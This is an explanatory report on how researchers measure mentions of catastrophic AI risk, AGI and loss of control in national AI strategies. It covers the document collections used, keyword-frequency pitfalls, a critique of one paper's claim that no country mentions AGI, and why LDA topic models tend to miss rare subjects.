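# How text-analysis studies measure mentions of catastrophic AI risk in national AI strategies

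## National AI strategies and the collections researchers draw on

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's goals or plans for artificial intelligence. Canada published the first in 2017, and more than ninety countries now have one. Most deal with research funding, skills, data, public services and ethics. Researchers use these strategies to compare how governments think about AI, because the documents share a subject and have much the same purpose. They count words, fit statistical models that sort words into topics, or label passages by hand or with a language model. Several such studies seem to support the conclusion that governments write little or nothing about the gravest dangers of AI, such as mass death or machines that people can no longer shut down. But this finding may be a result of the studies' methods, starting with which documents the researchers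 collected.

### Strategies, laws and codes

Researchers define a national AI strategy in different ways. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), an early survey for the Canadian research institute CIFAR, defined it as a set of coordinated government policies that aim to maximise AI's benefits and minimise its costs. Under this definition, a strategy could be a website, a white paper, a task-force report or a budget announcement. The United States had none, because it funded a great deal of AI research without an overall plan. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) used a simpler test, which requires a document to be strictly about AI and to cover the entire country. An "action plan" or "policy framework" can qualify, but a digital strategy with a chapter on AI does not, nor does a plan for one sector, such as Canada's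 AI strategy for its federal public service. This test is better for text analysis because it selects documents rather than policies.

A strategy states what a government intends, while laws and regulations bind people and companies. In its map of European AI policies, the consultancy Oxera (2026) distinguishes laws, which a legislature enacts, from regulations, which a government authority can issue without a vote in parliament. Oxera puts voluntary texts, such as guidelines and codes of practice, in a separate group, and an ethics code belongs there. Strategies often contain something like an ethics code, since Faveri and Bhasin found ethical AI use among the principles of 68 of the 74 strategies they read.

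A government may address a catastrophic risk in one type of text and leave it out of another. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, records that EU duties for makers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, including risk assessments for models with "systemic risk". These duties come from a law, the EU's AI Act, so a researcher who searched only the strategies of EU member states could miss them.

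Canada, China and Finland published strategies in 2017. Dutton counted 18 by November 2018, and the second edition of CIFAR's *Building an AI World* counted 27 countries and the European Union by January 2020. Counts for the end of 2020 differ. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) counted more than 30 countries and regions besides Canada, while Faveri and Bhasin, looking back several years later, counted 49 countries. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap, and a longer search the rest. Faveri and Bhasin counted 68 countries at the end of 2022 and 95 at the end of 2025, when another 30 were still writing a strategy. If only a fifth of those 30 have since published, the total passed 100 in 2026.

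According to Stanford HAI, emerging economies adopted more than half of the new national AI strategies in 2024. Lists of these strategies disagree about some countries. Stanford HAI lists Mexico and South Africa as still developing a strategy, while Faveri and Bhasin list both as having already published one.

### The risks in question

Five notions recur in the studies, and people often confuse them. The table defines each one and gives an invented example of a sentence that a government could put in a strategy.

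| Notion | Meaning | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | The possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the collapse of vital systems | "The ministry will prepare for an AI failure that cuts off power and payments across the country for weeks." |
| Existential risk | The possibility of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects | "Research grants will cover the question of whether AI could contribute to human extinction." |
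| Loss of control | A situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system | "The rail agency will report every case in which staff could no longer stop or correct the automated signalling system." |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks; definitions vary | "Our universities will aim to build, by 2035, AI that equals people at most kinds of mental work." |
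| General-purpose AI | AI models that can do many different tasks, whether or not they match people | "Teachers may use general-purpose AI models to plan lessons." |

The rail sentence describes a loss of control, but the result might only be a few hours of train delays. The sentence about universities states an ambition, mentions no risk, and does not use the term AGI. General-purpose AI is already in ordinary use, so a researcher who counts every mention of it as a mention of AGI will find AGI nearly everywhere. Some of these concepts overlap by definition. AGI would be a kind of general-purpose AI, though a general-purpose model need not be AGI. Existential risk is the extreme case of catastrophic risk, so a sentence about extinction concerns both, but a search for "catastrophic" would miss it.

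Some studies also look for CBRN uplift, the help an AI system gives to someone trying to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For example, a government might promise to screen orders for synthetic DNA because AI could help an attacker design a pathogen. This promise addresses a catastrophic risk but contains none of the terms in the table.

### The main collections

Faveri and Bhasin searched for a national AI strategy in each of 205 states. Researchers can save time by starting from an existing collection.

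The largest collection belongs to OECD.AI, the AI policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries. In March 2025, its page *National AI policies & strategies* (2021) offered over 1,000 policy initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU. That July, OECD.AI replaced the database with a new tool, now called the OECD.AI Policy Navigator (Price, 2025, *Introducing GAIIN*). The launch announcement, *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, listed over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. By 2026 the number had risen to 2,297, according to *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, which documents a tool OECD.AI built on top of the Navigator.

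Governments supply much of the material on OECD.AI. Each country has a national contact point, an official who submits entries voluntarily, and OECD.AI's analysts add more. New entries appear on the site immediately and are reviewed afterwards. The contact points validate their data twice a year. Entries are in English, with a field for the initiative's name in the original language.

Some of the growth reflects better coverage rather than new government activity. Before releasing the toolkit, OECD.AI staff searched for missing initiatives so that each policy option would have examples from several regions. The options fall under six headings: governance, research and investment, computing and energy, data, adoption, and skills. Catastrophic risk is not a heading, so the search did not target that subject. OECD.AI also plans to look for more material from lower-income and non-OECD economies,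 where the toolkit most often lacks examples.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), runs the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) with Purdue University. CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool* reports that AGORA holds more than 1,000 documents and that teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University will help expand it. New versions come out about once a month. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) went from version 1.24.0 in mid-January 2026 to version 1.30.0 in June.

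AGORA holds laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that address AI "directly and substantively", most of them American. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, reports that as of July 2024, 140 of the archive's 168 fully annotated documents were US federal laws or regulations, or parts of them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which later used a language model to classify about 1,000 AGORA documents, still describes them as predominantly English-language proposals from US government bodies and warns against taking them as representative of the world. According to the archive's documentation, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA (dataset)*, US documents predominate because staff try to collect every US federal AI law and regulation proposed or enacted since 2020, but add documents from other countries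 ad hoc.

Human annotators also tag each AGORA document from a list of 77 tags covering risks, harms, policy tools, incentives and economic sectors, and a second annotator reviews the work. They consider only operative text, meaning text with practical effect, and leave out tables of contents and explanatory preambles. If a government document warned of human extinction in its preamble and founded a research centre in its first article, it would get tags for the research centre but none for the warning. A word search of the full text, which AGORA also supplies, would still find the warning.

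Agreement among annotators also varies. Arnold and colleagues had two pairs of people tag the same 21 documents and measured their agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The overall score was 0.83, but the lowest score for a single tag was 0.43, so a researcher interested in one risk needs the score for that tag.

The third collection is the National AI Strategy Radar, a dashboard that shows which topics governments write about. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, made it with the accounting firm PwC. *Global AI Policy* (Yelizarova, 2022) reports that the documents came from the OECD database in February 2022, so the Radar is mostly an old copy of part of the OECD collection and gives little independent evidence. Yelizarova adds that a country without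 a mark on the map may well have AI documents that are not in the OECD database. The Radar applied a topic model, a statistical technique that groups words that tend to occur together, to thousands of pages. *Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing* (Yelizarova, 2022) acknowledges that the model could handle only English. The Institute planned quarterly updates and invited readers to send in documents and translations.

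The download was made in February 2022, so it lacks anything governments began to write about advanced AI after that. ChatGPT was released nine months later, and by Faveri and Bhasin's count at least 27 countries published their first strategy after 2022. They also observe that countries revising an earlier strategy give more weight to safety frameworks in their newer plans.

### How the choice of documents changes the answer

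An entry in the OECD database is a record about a policy, which may be a strategy, a funding programme, a committee or a law, and not the text of the policy itself. The toolkit documentation lists 2,297 initiatives but only 1,091 documents, so for many initiatives researchers can search only the record, which may be nearly empty. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) has an entry for the Navigator itself that gives a start year, a status and the label "non-binding", but has "To be determined" in place of a description. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, a tally of an earlier version of the database, left out blank entries and duplicates, including a second record of Argentina's national AI plan.

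The result can depend heavily on which texts a researcher searches. Suppose ten countries each have a strategy with one paragraph on loss of control, and each has entered twenty initiatives in the database, including the strategy. A researcher who reads the strategies finds the subject in all ten countries. One who opens the documents behind all 200 initiatives finds it in 5 per cent of them. One who searches only the short descriptions probably finds nothing. All three results are correct for the texts searched, but only the first shows how many countries discuss the subject in their strategies, which is what people usually want to know.

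Old versions cause a similar problem. Dutton analysed only what each government first announced. Faveri and Bhasin included both originals and updates and counted each update as another strategy, so their 74 strategies cover fewer than 74 countries. If a government left AGI out of its 2019 plan but discussed it in a 2025 revision, a study of first versions would record no mention, a study of current versions would record a mention, and a study of all versions would record a mention in one text out of two. An older corpus (the set of documents a study analyses) can also miss recent mentions, and 51 of Faveri and Bhasin's 74 texts date from 2022 or earlier. Some compilers do remove old material. Oxera, which takes most of its entries from the OECD, removed six policies in June 2026 because they had expired the year before.

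A collection can also leave out defence material. Faveri and Bhasin excluded the AI strategy of Canada's defence department and armed forces, correctly under their definition. They then found national security among the goals of only 15 of 74 strategies, and they suggest that governments may be putting the subject in separate security plans. Those plans could also be where a state discusses losing control of an autonomous weapon. AGORA's compilers, by contrast, split the yearly US defence authorisation acts into parts and enter the parts on AI as separate documents. Military AI will therefore look like a major concern in AGORA and a minor one in Faveri and Bhasin's corpus, whatever the governments think.

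Researchers cannot obtain some strategies. Faveri and Bhasin list ten jurisdictions, including Ghana and Iran, whose strategies exist but were inaccessible, and they also excluded strategies that were not in English. Digital Action's *A Mapping of National AI Strategies Across Select SWANA Countries* (2026), on South-West Asia and North Africa, found that Morocco had published no relevant policies. Its researchers could not locate Tunisia's strategy, although the government and the press had both referred to it. A blank for Tunisia in a table of results therefore means only that researchers have not read the strategy. It is not a confirmed absence, which is a recorded finding that researchers searched a text or jurisdiction fully and found nothing on the subject.

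### False hits and misses

Even with the right document, a text-analysis method can produce false hits and misses. A false hit is a passage that the method counts although it is not about the subject. For example, a search for "loss of control" will pick up a sentence about citizens' loss of control over their personal data. A miss is a relevant passage that the method fails to count. A search for "AGI" would miss a sentence that describes AI equaling people at most kinds of mental work but doesn't use the term. Researchers can usually remove false hits by reading the passages the method returns, but misses are harder to find because they aren't among those passages.

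When a study finds no mentions of a risk, the only possible error is that it missed some. Suppose that seven strategies in a corpus each contain a passage on loss of control, and that a method catches each passage with probability *r*. If the catches are independent, the chance of missing all seven is (1 − *r*)⁷. If *r* is 0.9, that chance is one in ten million, and a result of zero would be strong evidence that the passages do not exist. If *r* is 0.05, the chance is about 70 per cent, and a result of zero is likely whether or not governments have written about the subject. Assuming independence also understates the chance of missing all seven, because a list of categories with no place for loss of control will miss every passage for the same reason.

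Hardly any study of national AI strategies reports a figure for *r*. A reader can still estimate it roughly from each study's corpus, search words and categories, by judging whether its method could have found mentions of catastrophic risk if the strategies contained them.

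## Keyword counts and the claim that no country mentions AGI

Counting words is the simplest way to compare government texts on AI, and anyone with the same files can repeat it. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Athens University of Economics and Business, counts ten keywords in official documents from around the world. It also reports that none of the documents from the eleven countries studied addresses AGI. That finding does not come from the keyword counts, and it is probably wrong about Russia.

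### How to count keywords

Researchers first choose search terms, which exclude any text that uses only other words. For example, Stanford HAI's tracker of US state laws includes a bill only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it would omit a law on "automated decision systems" that never used the phrase. Stanford HAI warns that this method probably captures only part of state policy.

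Researchers must also decide which word forms count as a match. An exact search for "secure" finds only that word. A search for the stem "secur" also finds "security", but it picks up "securities" in passages on financial markets too. The loosest search matches a string of letters anywhere, even inside longer words. If it ignores capitals, a search for "AGI" will match "managing", "imaging" and "agile", so a strategy with a chapter on hospital scans will appear to mention AGI many times.

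Long documents contain more of almost every word, so researchers usually divide the number of hits by the length of the document. This gives the relative frequency:

relative frequency (%) = 100 × (hits for the term ÷ total words in the document)

If a strategy of 8,000 words mentions "risk" twelve times, the word's frequency is 0.15 per cent. Many researchers first delete stopwords, which are common words such as "the" and "of". This shortens the document and so raises the frequency of every remaining word. If a third of the 8,000 words were stopwords, deleting them would raise the frequency of "risk" to 0.225 per cent.

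Researchers spend much of their time on such choices. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes an attempt to show which words British MPs use alongside "artificial intelligence". The researchers had the speeches and expected to need a few lines of code, but half a year later they were still refining their filters, cut-offs and stopwords.

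Researchers can also report the share of documents that mention a subject at least once, instead of counting words. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) does this for companies' annual reports. The number of reports that mention AI risk rose 23-fold, from 28 in 2020 to 643 in 2025, but their share rose only about fifteen-fold, from 2.8 to 41.2 per cent, because the corpus had grown. For a rare term such as "existential risk", the share of documents is probably the better measure. A government that takes the subject seriously may name it only once, and a single mention in more than 200,000 words rounds to zero per cent at three decimal places.

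### The ten keywords

Koundouri and colleagues chose eleven countries whose documents were freely available online: Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the UK and the US. They added texts from the EU, the African Union, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OECD. The keywords were "risk", "trustworthiness", "privacy", "reliability", "intellectual property", "safe", "secure", "liability", "explainable" and "ethic".

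The paper gives two accounts of how the researchers chose these keywords. In one, they took them from academic work on AI. In the other, they picked the ten most frequent words in the documents. The second account can't be right as it stands, because "trustworthiness" scores zero for six of the ten countries in the results. Russia is one of the eleven countries studied but has no row in the results. The table below shows the four most common keywords as percentages of all words.

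| Text | "risk" | "safe" | "privacy" | "ethic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.885 | 0.681 | 0.297 | 0.227 |
| Canada | 0.529 | 0.200 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| China | 0.046 | 0.139 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| India | 0.236 | 0.111 | 0.154 | 0.211 |
| Israel | 0.674 | 0.215 | 0.245 | 0.368 |
| Japan | 0.230 | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.207 |
| Norway | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.122 | 0.184 |
| South Africa | 0.167 | 0.195 | 0.111 | 0.528 |
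| UK | 0.742 | 0.513 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| US | 0.516 | 0.301 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| African Union strategy | 0.415 | 0.201 | 0.046 | 0.242 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 0.239 | 0.359 | 0.120 | 0.000 |
| Explanatory report on the convention | 0.317 | 0.106 | 0.085 | 0.021 |
| EU AI Act | 0.885 | 0.198 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| OECD Belgrade declaration | 0.380 | 0.253 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| OECD New Delhi declaration | 0.381 | 0.761 | 0.000 | 0.127 |
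| UNESCO recommendation | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.119 | 0.788 |

No country scores above 0.16 per cent on any of the other six keywords. Koundouri and colleagues interpret keyword frequency as a sign of priority. On their reading, the UK, Australia, Israel and the US focus on risk and safety, South Africa gives ethics a higher priority, and the six rarer keywords attract little interest at the national level.

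The other half of the paper is about academic research. The researchers collected 1,639 papers on AI law and 1,015 on AGI from OpenAlex, a database of scientific literature. The US, China, Russia and the UK publish the most on both subjects. Because the literature on AI law is growing faster, the researchers hope that legislation will keep up with AGI. But academics can publish a lot about AI law without any government acting on it, and these figures don't measure what the official documents contain.

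### Short documents and long ones

The numbers of hits behind the percentages differ widely. China's non-zero values are all 0.046, 0.093 or 0.139 per cent, a ratio of about 1 to 2 to 3. The simplest explanation is that each of these keywords occurred one, two or three times. If so, the text must have had between 2,151 and 2,162 words for the counts to round to these percentages. Two, four and six hits in a text twice as long would give the same percentages, but then the counts for all seven keywords with non-zero values would have to be even.

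The word "risk" probably occurs once in the Chinese text. The UK's smallest non-zero value is 0.002 per cent, so the UK material has at least 40,000 words and about 300 mentions of "risk". The UK's frequency of 0.742 per cent is 16 times China's. One more "risk" in the Chinese text would double China's frequency to 0.093 per cent and make the UK's only eight times as high, whereas one more in the UK material would raise the UK's frequency only to about 0.744 per cent. A translator who chose "risk" over "danger" in a single sentence could therefore halve the ratio between the two countries' frequencies.

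The OECD's New Delhi declaration has the highest score for "safe" of all seventeen texts, almost four times that of the EU AI Act. But the declaration's percentages are consistent with only six hits in a text of about 790 words, while the Act must have at least 130 hits.

The same arithmetic raises doubts about which texts the researchers counted. The values for the Council of Europe's convention on AI fit a text of about 835 words, which is very short for a treaty. The link in the paper's appendix leads to a web page about the convention, so the researchers may have counted the words on that page. For the UK, the implied text seems too long. The appendix lists an action plan and a bill, which together would rarely run to 40,000 words, so the count may include text from an unlisted document.

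Iluobe and Selvan (2026) also had a small and mixed set of texts in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, their study of African governments' AI policies. They judged the documents too few and too varied in genre, length and language for topic models or trained classifiers, so they read every one in full. A full reading would also have been practical for eleven countries.

### What the keywords miss

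None of the ten keywords names a catastrophic risk. "Risk" and "safe" come closest, but they cover everything from a biased hiring tool to a pandemic. In the EU AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants, and the term accounts for many of the hits for "risk". If a government added a chapter on human extinction and losing control of AI without using any of the ten words, the document would be longer, so every percentage in its row would fall.

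Some low scores also depend on the form of the keyword. A count of "trustworthiness" misses "trustworthy", as in the stock phrase "trustworthy AI". Likewise, "secure" misses "security", and "explainable" misses "explainability". The researchers list all three as subjects that attract little national interest, but the low counts don't establish that, because a government may use the other form of the word.

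The search seems to have matched at least one keyword inside longer words. Policy documents rarely use "ethic" in the singular, so UNESCO's 0.788 per cent must come mostly from "ethics" and "ethical". If the search treated every keyword this way, it also counted "safety" and "safeguard" under "safe", and "reliability" under "liability". The table fits this explanation, since "liability" scores at least as high as "reliability" in all seventeen rows. In several rows, such as Norway and the US, the two scores are equal, as they would be if the text never mentioned liability and the search counted each "reliability" under both keywords. This isn't proof, but anyone with the files could check it in a few minutes.

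### Whether the documents mention AGI

AGI was not one of the ten keywords, and the paper does not describe how the researchers looked for it. They can't have used a string search that ignored capitals, because it would have matched words like "managing" and "agile" and returned more than zero results. They may have searched for "AGI" in capitals or for "artificial general intelligence", or relied on their reading of the documents.

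The paper also states the finding in two ways. According to the abstract, none of the countries' official AI documents addresses AGI. According to the conclusion, the term AGI does not appear in any of the official AI laws examined. The second claim is narrower, because a document can discuss AGI without using the term. The two versions also describe the corpus differently, as "documents" and as "laws". The appendix lists these texts:

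| Country | Documents listed | National AI strategy included? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Proposed mandatory guardrails; a consultation on responsible AI | No |
| Canada | A paper explaining a proposed AI law; the national strategy's web page | Yes |
| China | Regulations on generative AI, recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and AI weather services | No |
| India | The 2018 strategy; two acts, a set of internet rules and a proposed act | Yes |
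| Israel | A 2023 policy on AI regulation and ethics; draft privacy guidelines | No |
| Japan | An interim report by government advisers; an AI bill | No |
| Norway | The 2020 strategy | Yes |
| Russia | The 2019 strategy and its 2024 amendments; an ethics code; two federal laws | Yes |
| South Africa | The 2024 national policy framework | Yes |
| UK | The 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan; a House of Lords bill | Yes |
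| US | Two 2025 memoranda to federal agencies | No |

Only six of the eleven countries have a strategy on the list, even counting South Africa's framework and the UK's action plan. Enacted laws and regulations also make up a minority of the list. The abstract's phrase "official AI documents" is more accurate, but some of the linked sources aren't official. The links for Japan's bill lead to a newspaper article and a law firm's blog, and the link for India's proposed act leads to a private current-affairs website.

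The working paper's selection of documents makes mentions of AGI less likely. India's Information Technology Act dates from 2000, long before governments began to write AI strategies. The two US memoranda tell agencies how to use and buy AI. The selection leaves out China's 2017 strategy and the UK's 2021 national strategy, which contains a sentence on the risk of AGI. The White House published a broad national plan, America's AI Action Plan, in July 2025, two months after the working paper.

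Russia is the most serious problem for the claim. The appendix includes Decree No. 124 of February 2024, which amended the national strategy. According to DataGuidance's *Russia*, a legal news item on the decree, the amendments added a definition of "strong artificial intelligence". This is an older name for roughly what others call AGI. A search for "AGI" would miss it, so the conclusion's narrow statement about the term may still be true. But a strategy that defines strong AI addresses the subject, so the abstract's statement is probably false.

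Language may have contributed to the error. The appendix links to an English translation of the 2019 strategy, CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), but for the 2024 amendments it links to the Russian government's publication site, where an English search term would find nothing.

Koundouri and colleagues suggest two reasons why the documents don't mention AGI. Lawmakers may consider existing laws adequate, or they may think special laws will be necessary only once someone has built AGI. Both are possible, but a simpler explanation is that many of these documents are about other things, such as data protection or government purchasing. The researchers concede that AGI has no consistent working definition and that their paper doesn't account for this, so it is difficult to determine whether current policies deal with AGI adequately.

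Governments also discuss AGI outside their strategies and laws. The researchers found no mention of AGI in the UK's action plan or its bill, but in December 2025 a minister said in a written answer to the House of Lords that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

### Frequency and commitment

Even a perfect count would not show how much a government intends to do. In the Athens paper, Australia ties with the EU AI Act for the highest frequency of "risk", and China has the lowest of all seventeen texts. But the paper describes Australia's approach to risk as a voluntary framework moving towards binding standards, and China's as prescriptive, with mandatory registration and content controls. Ranking the two countries by their use of the word would therefore put the strength of their current rules in the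 wrong order.

This happens partly because different kinds of text use words differently. A consultation paper discusses risks at length to get views on what to do about them, while a regulation may only require companies to register their models. Repetition also affects the counts, because a legal category such as "high-risk AI system" has to appear in every article that applies to it. Stanford HAI makes the same point about counting laws, since one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

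A keyword count also doesn't distinguish between taking a risk seriously and dismissing it. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* compiles what national leaders said about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2023. Among leaders who discussed existential risk, it found positions ranging from calls for serious global action, by Israel and the UK, to complete dismissal, by Malta. If all three had used the words "existential risk" once in speeches of equal length, they would have received the same score.

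Some researchers try to measure attitudes directly. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) used a language model to score members of the US Congress on their views about AI and AGI. It found roughly 20 members who seemed to take AGI seriously, and no substantial quotes about AI from 151 others. Some of those 151 may have strong opinions that they had not expressed anywhere the model searched.

A keyword count can still show whether a phrase occurs in a set of files, provided the researcher publishes the list of files, the exact search terms and the matching rules. Counts can also show when a phrase first appeared in successive versions of a strategy. For a rare subject, their best use is probably to find the passages worth reading. For these purposes, the number of hits and their page numbers are more useful than a percentage.

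### Counts of AGI and existential risk

Nobody appears to have published a count of "AGI", "existential risk" or "loss of control" across a large set of national AI strategies. Comparisons of many countries cover other subjects. For example, Spill's *How countries write their AI futures*, by the founders of a policy-mapping platform, scores the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes, none of which is catastrophic risk: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. It scores the text as a whole instead of using keywords, so two countries with different vocabularies could still get similar scores.

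*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is the closest substitute for a direct count. It looked for provisions on loss of control and CBRN uplift and judged them by meaning, so a provision could qualify without using either term. It covered rules and other governance instruments, but not national strategies as such.

Counts from parliaments are larger but no more specific. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) found 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 the year before. This total includes any mention of AI, so a mention in a debate about exam cheating counts the same as one in a debate about extinction.

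The subject does come up at the UN. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence at 2024 United Nations* reports that heads of state and government spoke about existential threats from AI in that year's General Debate. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, a summary of a September 2025 Security Council debate, reports that speakers warned that the misuse of AI, especially by armed forces, could threaten humanity's existence. Neither source counts mentions, so neither can show what share of governments raised the issue.

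The best model for a proper count is *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), although it covers a different subject, what politicians in 33 national parliaments say about AI and work. Its corpus has 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg first searched the corpus with multilingual dictionaries of terms for AI, automation and related technologies, which they deliberately made too broad. The search found 19,411 speeches, rising from 1.06 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026. A language model then screened these speeches and kept the 5,317 (27 per cent) that dealt with work.

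The first search has to be broad, because no later step can recover a speech that it misses. Chueri and Törnberg also checked the model against a person who coded 538 speeches. Judged by that person's coding, the model found 95.7 per cent of the relevant speeches, and 96.9 per cent of those it selected were relevant. We can probably learn little about the first search from this check, because a speech that the dictionaries missed would not normally have reached the model or the coder.

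The same procedure would work for AGI in national strategies, and it would take much less effort with around a hundred documents than with 1.5 million speeches. The first search would need to include "strong AI", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" as well as "AGI", along with the equivalents in each original language, such as the Chinese term for general AI. A person could then read every passage the search returned. To estimate how many mentions it missed, the researchers would also have to read in full some strategies where it found nothing.

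## Topic models and why rare subjects disappear from them

A keyword count finds only the words a researcher thought to search for. A topic model groups words that tend to occur together, so researchers don't have to choose the subjects in advance. Studies of national AI strategies have used topic models since at least 2020. They report topics on skills, data, industry and regulation, and apparently none on AGI, catastrophic risk or loss of control. They would probably have reported the same topics even if every strategy had contained a paragraph on AGI.

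### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

The most common topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which the computer scientists David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. In LDA, each document is a mixture of topics, and each topic is a list of every word in the corpus with a probability for each. A topic on education would have high probabilities for "school" and "training" and a tiny one for "tractor". Researchers label each topic themselves after looking at its most probable words, usually the top ten.

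Söderwall and Telešova (2025), in *A Comparative Study with LDA and BERTopic*, a master's thesis from Gothenburg, describe the imaginary writing process behind the model. To write a document, a machine first draws a mixture of topics, such as 60 per cent skills and 40 per cent regulation. For each word, it picks a topic at random in those proportions and then picks a word at random from that topic. Nobody writes strategies like this, but the assumption gives a simple formula for the probability that a word in document *d* is the word *w*:

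P(*w* | *d*) = Σₖ θ(*d*, *k*) × β(*k*, *w*)

Here θ(*d*, *k*) is the share of topic *k* in document *d*, β(*k*, *w*) is the probability of word *w* in topic *k*, and the sum runs over all *K* topics. Suppose "training" has a probability of 0.02 in the skills topic and 0.001 in the regulation topic. In the document above, the word's probability is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0124, so it should make up about 1.2 per cent of the text.

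To fit the model, a computer starts with only the words and looks for the topics and mixtures that make the whole corpus most probable. Standard LDA ignores word order and uses only the number of times each word occurs in each document, so it treats "AI will not escape human control" and "human control will not escape AI" as the same text. Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023) write in *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* that LDA considers the words around each word, but this is not true of standard LDA.

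### Choosing the number of topics

Researchers have to set the number of topics, *K*, before they fit the model. They usually try several values and compare the results. Two common scores are coherence, which measures whether a topic's top words tend to occur together, and perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. Researchers may also check stability, because LDA starts from random numbers and can produce different topics each time it runs. Finally, they judge whether the topics make sense.

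These checks led to very different numbers of topics. Singh and colleagues chose 15 for their national plans because that number did well on stability and coherence. Another team, which studied 31 strategies, consulted four statistical benchmarks and then chose three topics because larger numbers were harder to interpret. Söderwall and Telešova divided their corpus into four parts, tried 5, 10 and 15 topics for each, and chose 10 or 15.

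These checks suit a readable overview, but none of them measures whether a model finds rare subjects, and preferring a few clear topics makes finding one less likely. Preferring stable topics may have the same effect. Singh and colleagues used ensemble LDA, which runs the model many times and keeps the topics that recur. If a topic on a rare subject appeared in only one run, this step would probably discard it. Their results show only eight of the 15 topics, so this step may have removed the other seven.

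### The main studies

The earliest topic models used small corpora. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes an early study that used LDA to group 12 national strategies, most of which focused on leadership and innovation. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) lists later topic models of Chinese data policy and of AI policy in China, the EU and the US. The Future of Life Institute's Radar also used a topic model.

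Five studies are more useful for comparing countries. One, presented at a conference in October 2020, analysed policy documents from 25 countries. Another analysed 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021. Singh and colleagues, at George Mason University, covered 54 countries, counting the EU as one. Söderwall and Telešova used documents linked from the OECD database. *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (Bendob, 2026), a study for the Arab Monetary Fund, compared eleven Arab countries.

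| Study | Date of the documents | Method | Where safety language went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-country study | To 2020 | Topic model, clustering, reverse topic search | Probably into one of eleven ethical principles |
| 31-strategy study | 2017 to 2021 | Hand coding; LDA with three topics | "Control", with ethics, regulation, data and national security |
| Singh and colleagues | To mid-2023 | Ensemble LDA | Topics with words such as "cybersecurity", "attack", "harm" and "trustworthy" |
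| Söderwall and Telešova | To early 2025, many much older | LDA and BERTopic | Topics on vehicle testing, military law, data protection and supervision of algorithms |
| Bendob | Mostly undated; several from 2018 to 2021 | Fixed word list | "Regulation and Ethics", with "safety standards", "security" and "oversight" |

The corpora that end in 2020, 2021 and 2023 are now history, because most governments had not yet had time to respond to ChatGPT.

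The 25-country study counted how often documents referred to eleven ethical principles. These are probably the eleven in a 2019 survey of ethics guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, which the study cites. That survey places safety under "non-maleficence", the duty to do no harm, so a count under that heading would combine a warning about human extinction with a promise to test medical software. The study's summary reports differences between geographical and cultural groups of countries but does not mention AGI or catastrophe.

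The team that studied 31 strategies began with 41. It dropped seven because it could not find an English text, and three because they covered more than AI. The researchers read the rest and labelled every passage about what the government would do, which produced a list of thirteen state functions. Human capital appeared in all 31 strategies and national security in eight. The researchers grouped the functions under three themes: development, control and promotion. Separately, they fitted an LDA topic model with three topics, gave the topics the same three names, and averaged the two sets of results for each country. In the averaged results, Russia, China, Japan and South Korea prioritised development, most EU members prioritised control, and the UK and US prioritised promotion.

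None of the thirteen functions concerns catastrophic risk. A plan to prevent a catastrophe would have to go under regulation, ethics or national security, and a warning without a plan might get no label. The corpus contained at least one relevant passage, a sentence on the risk of AGI in the UK's strategy of September 2021, but the UK appears in the results only as a country that prioritises promotion.

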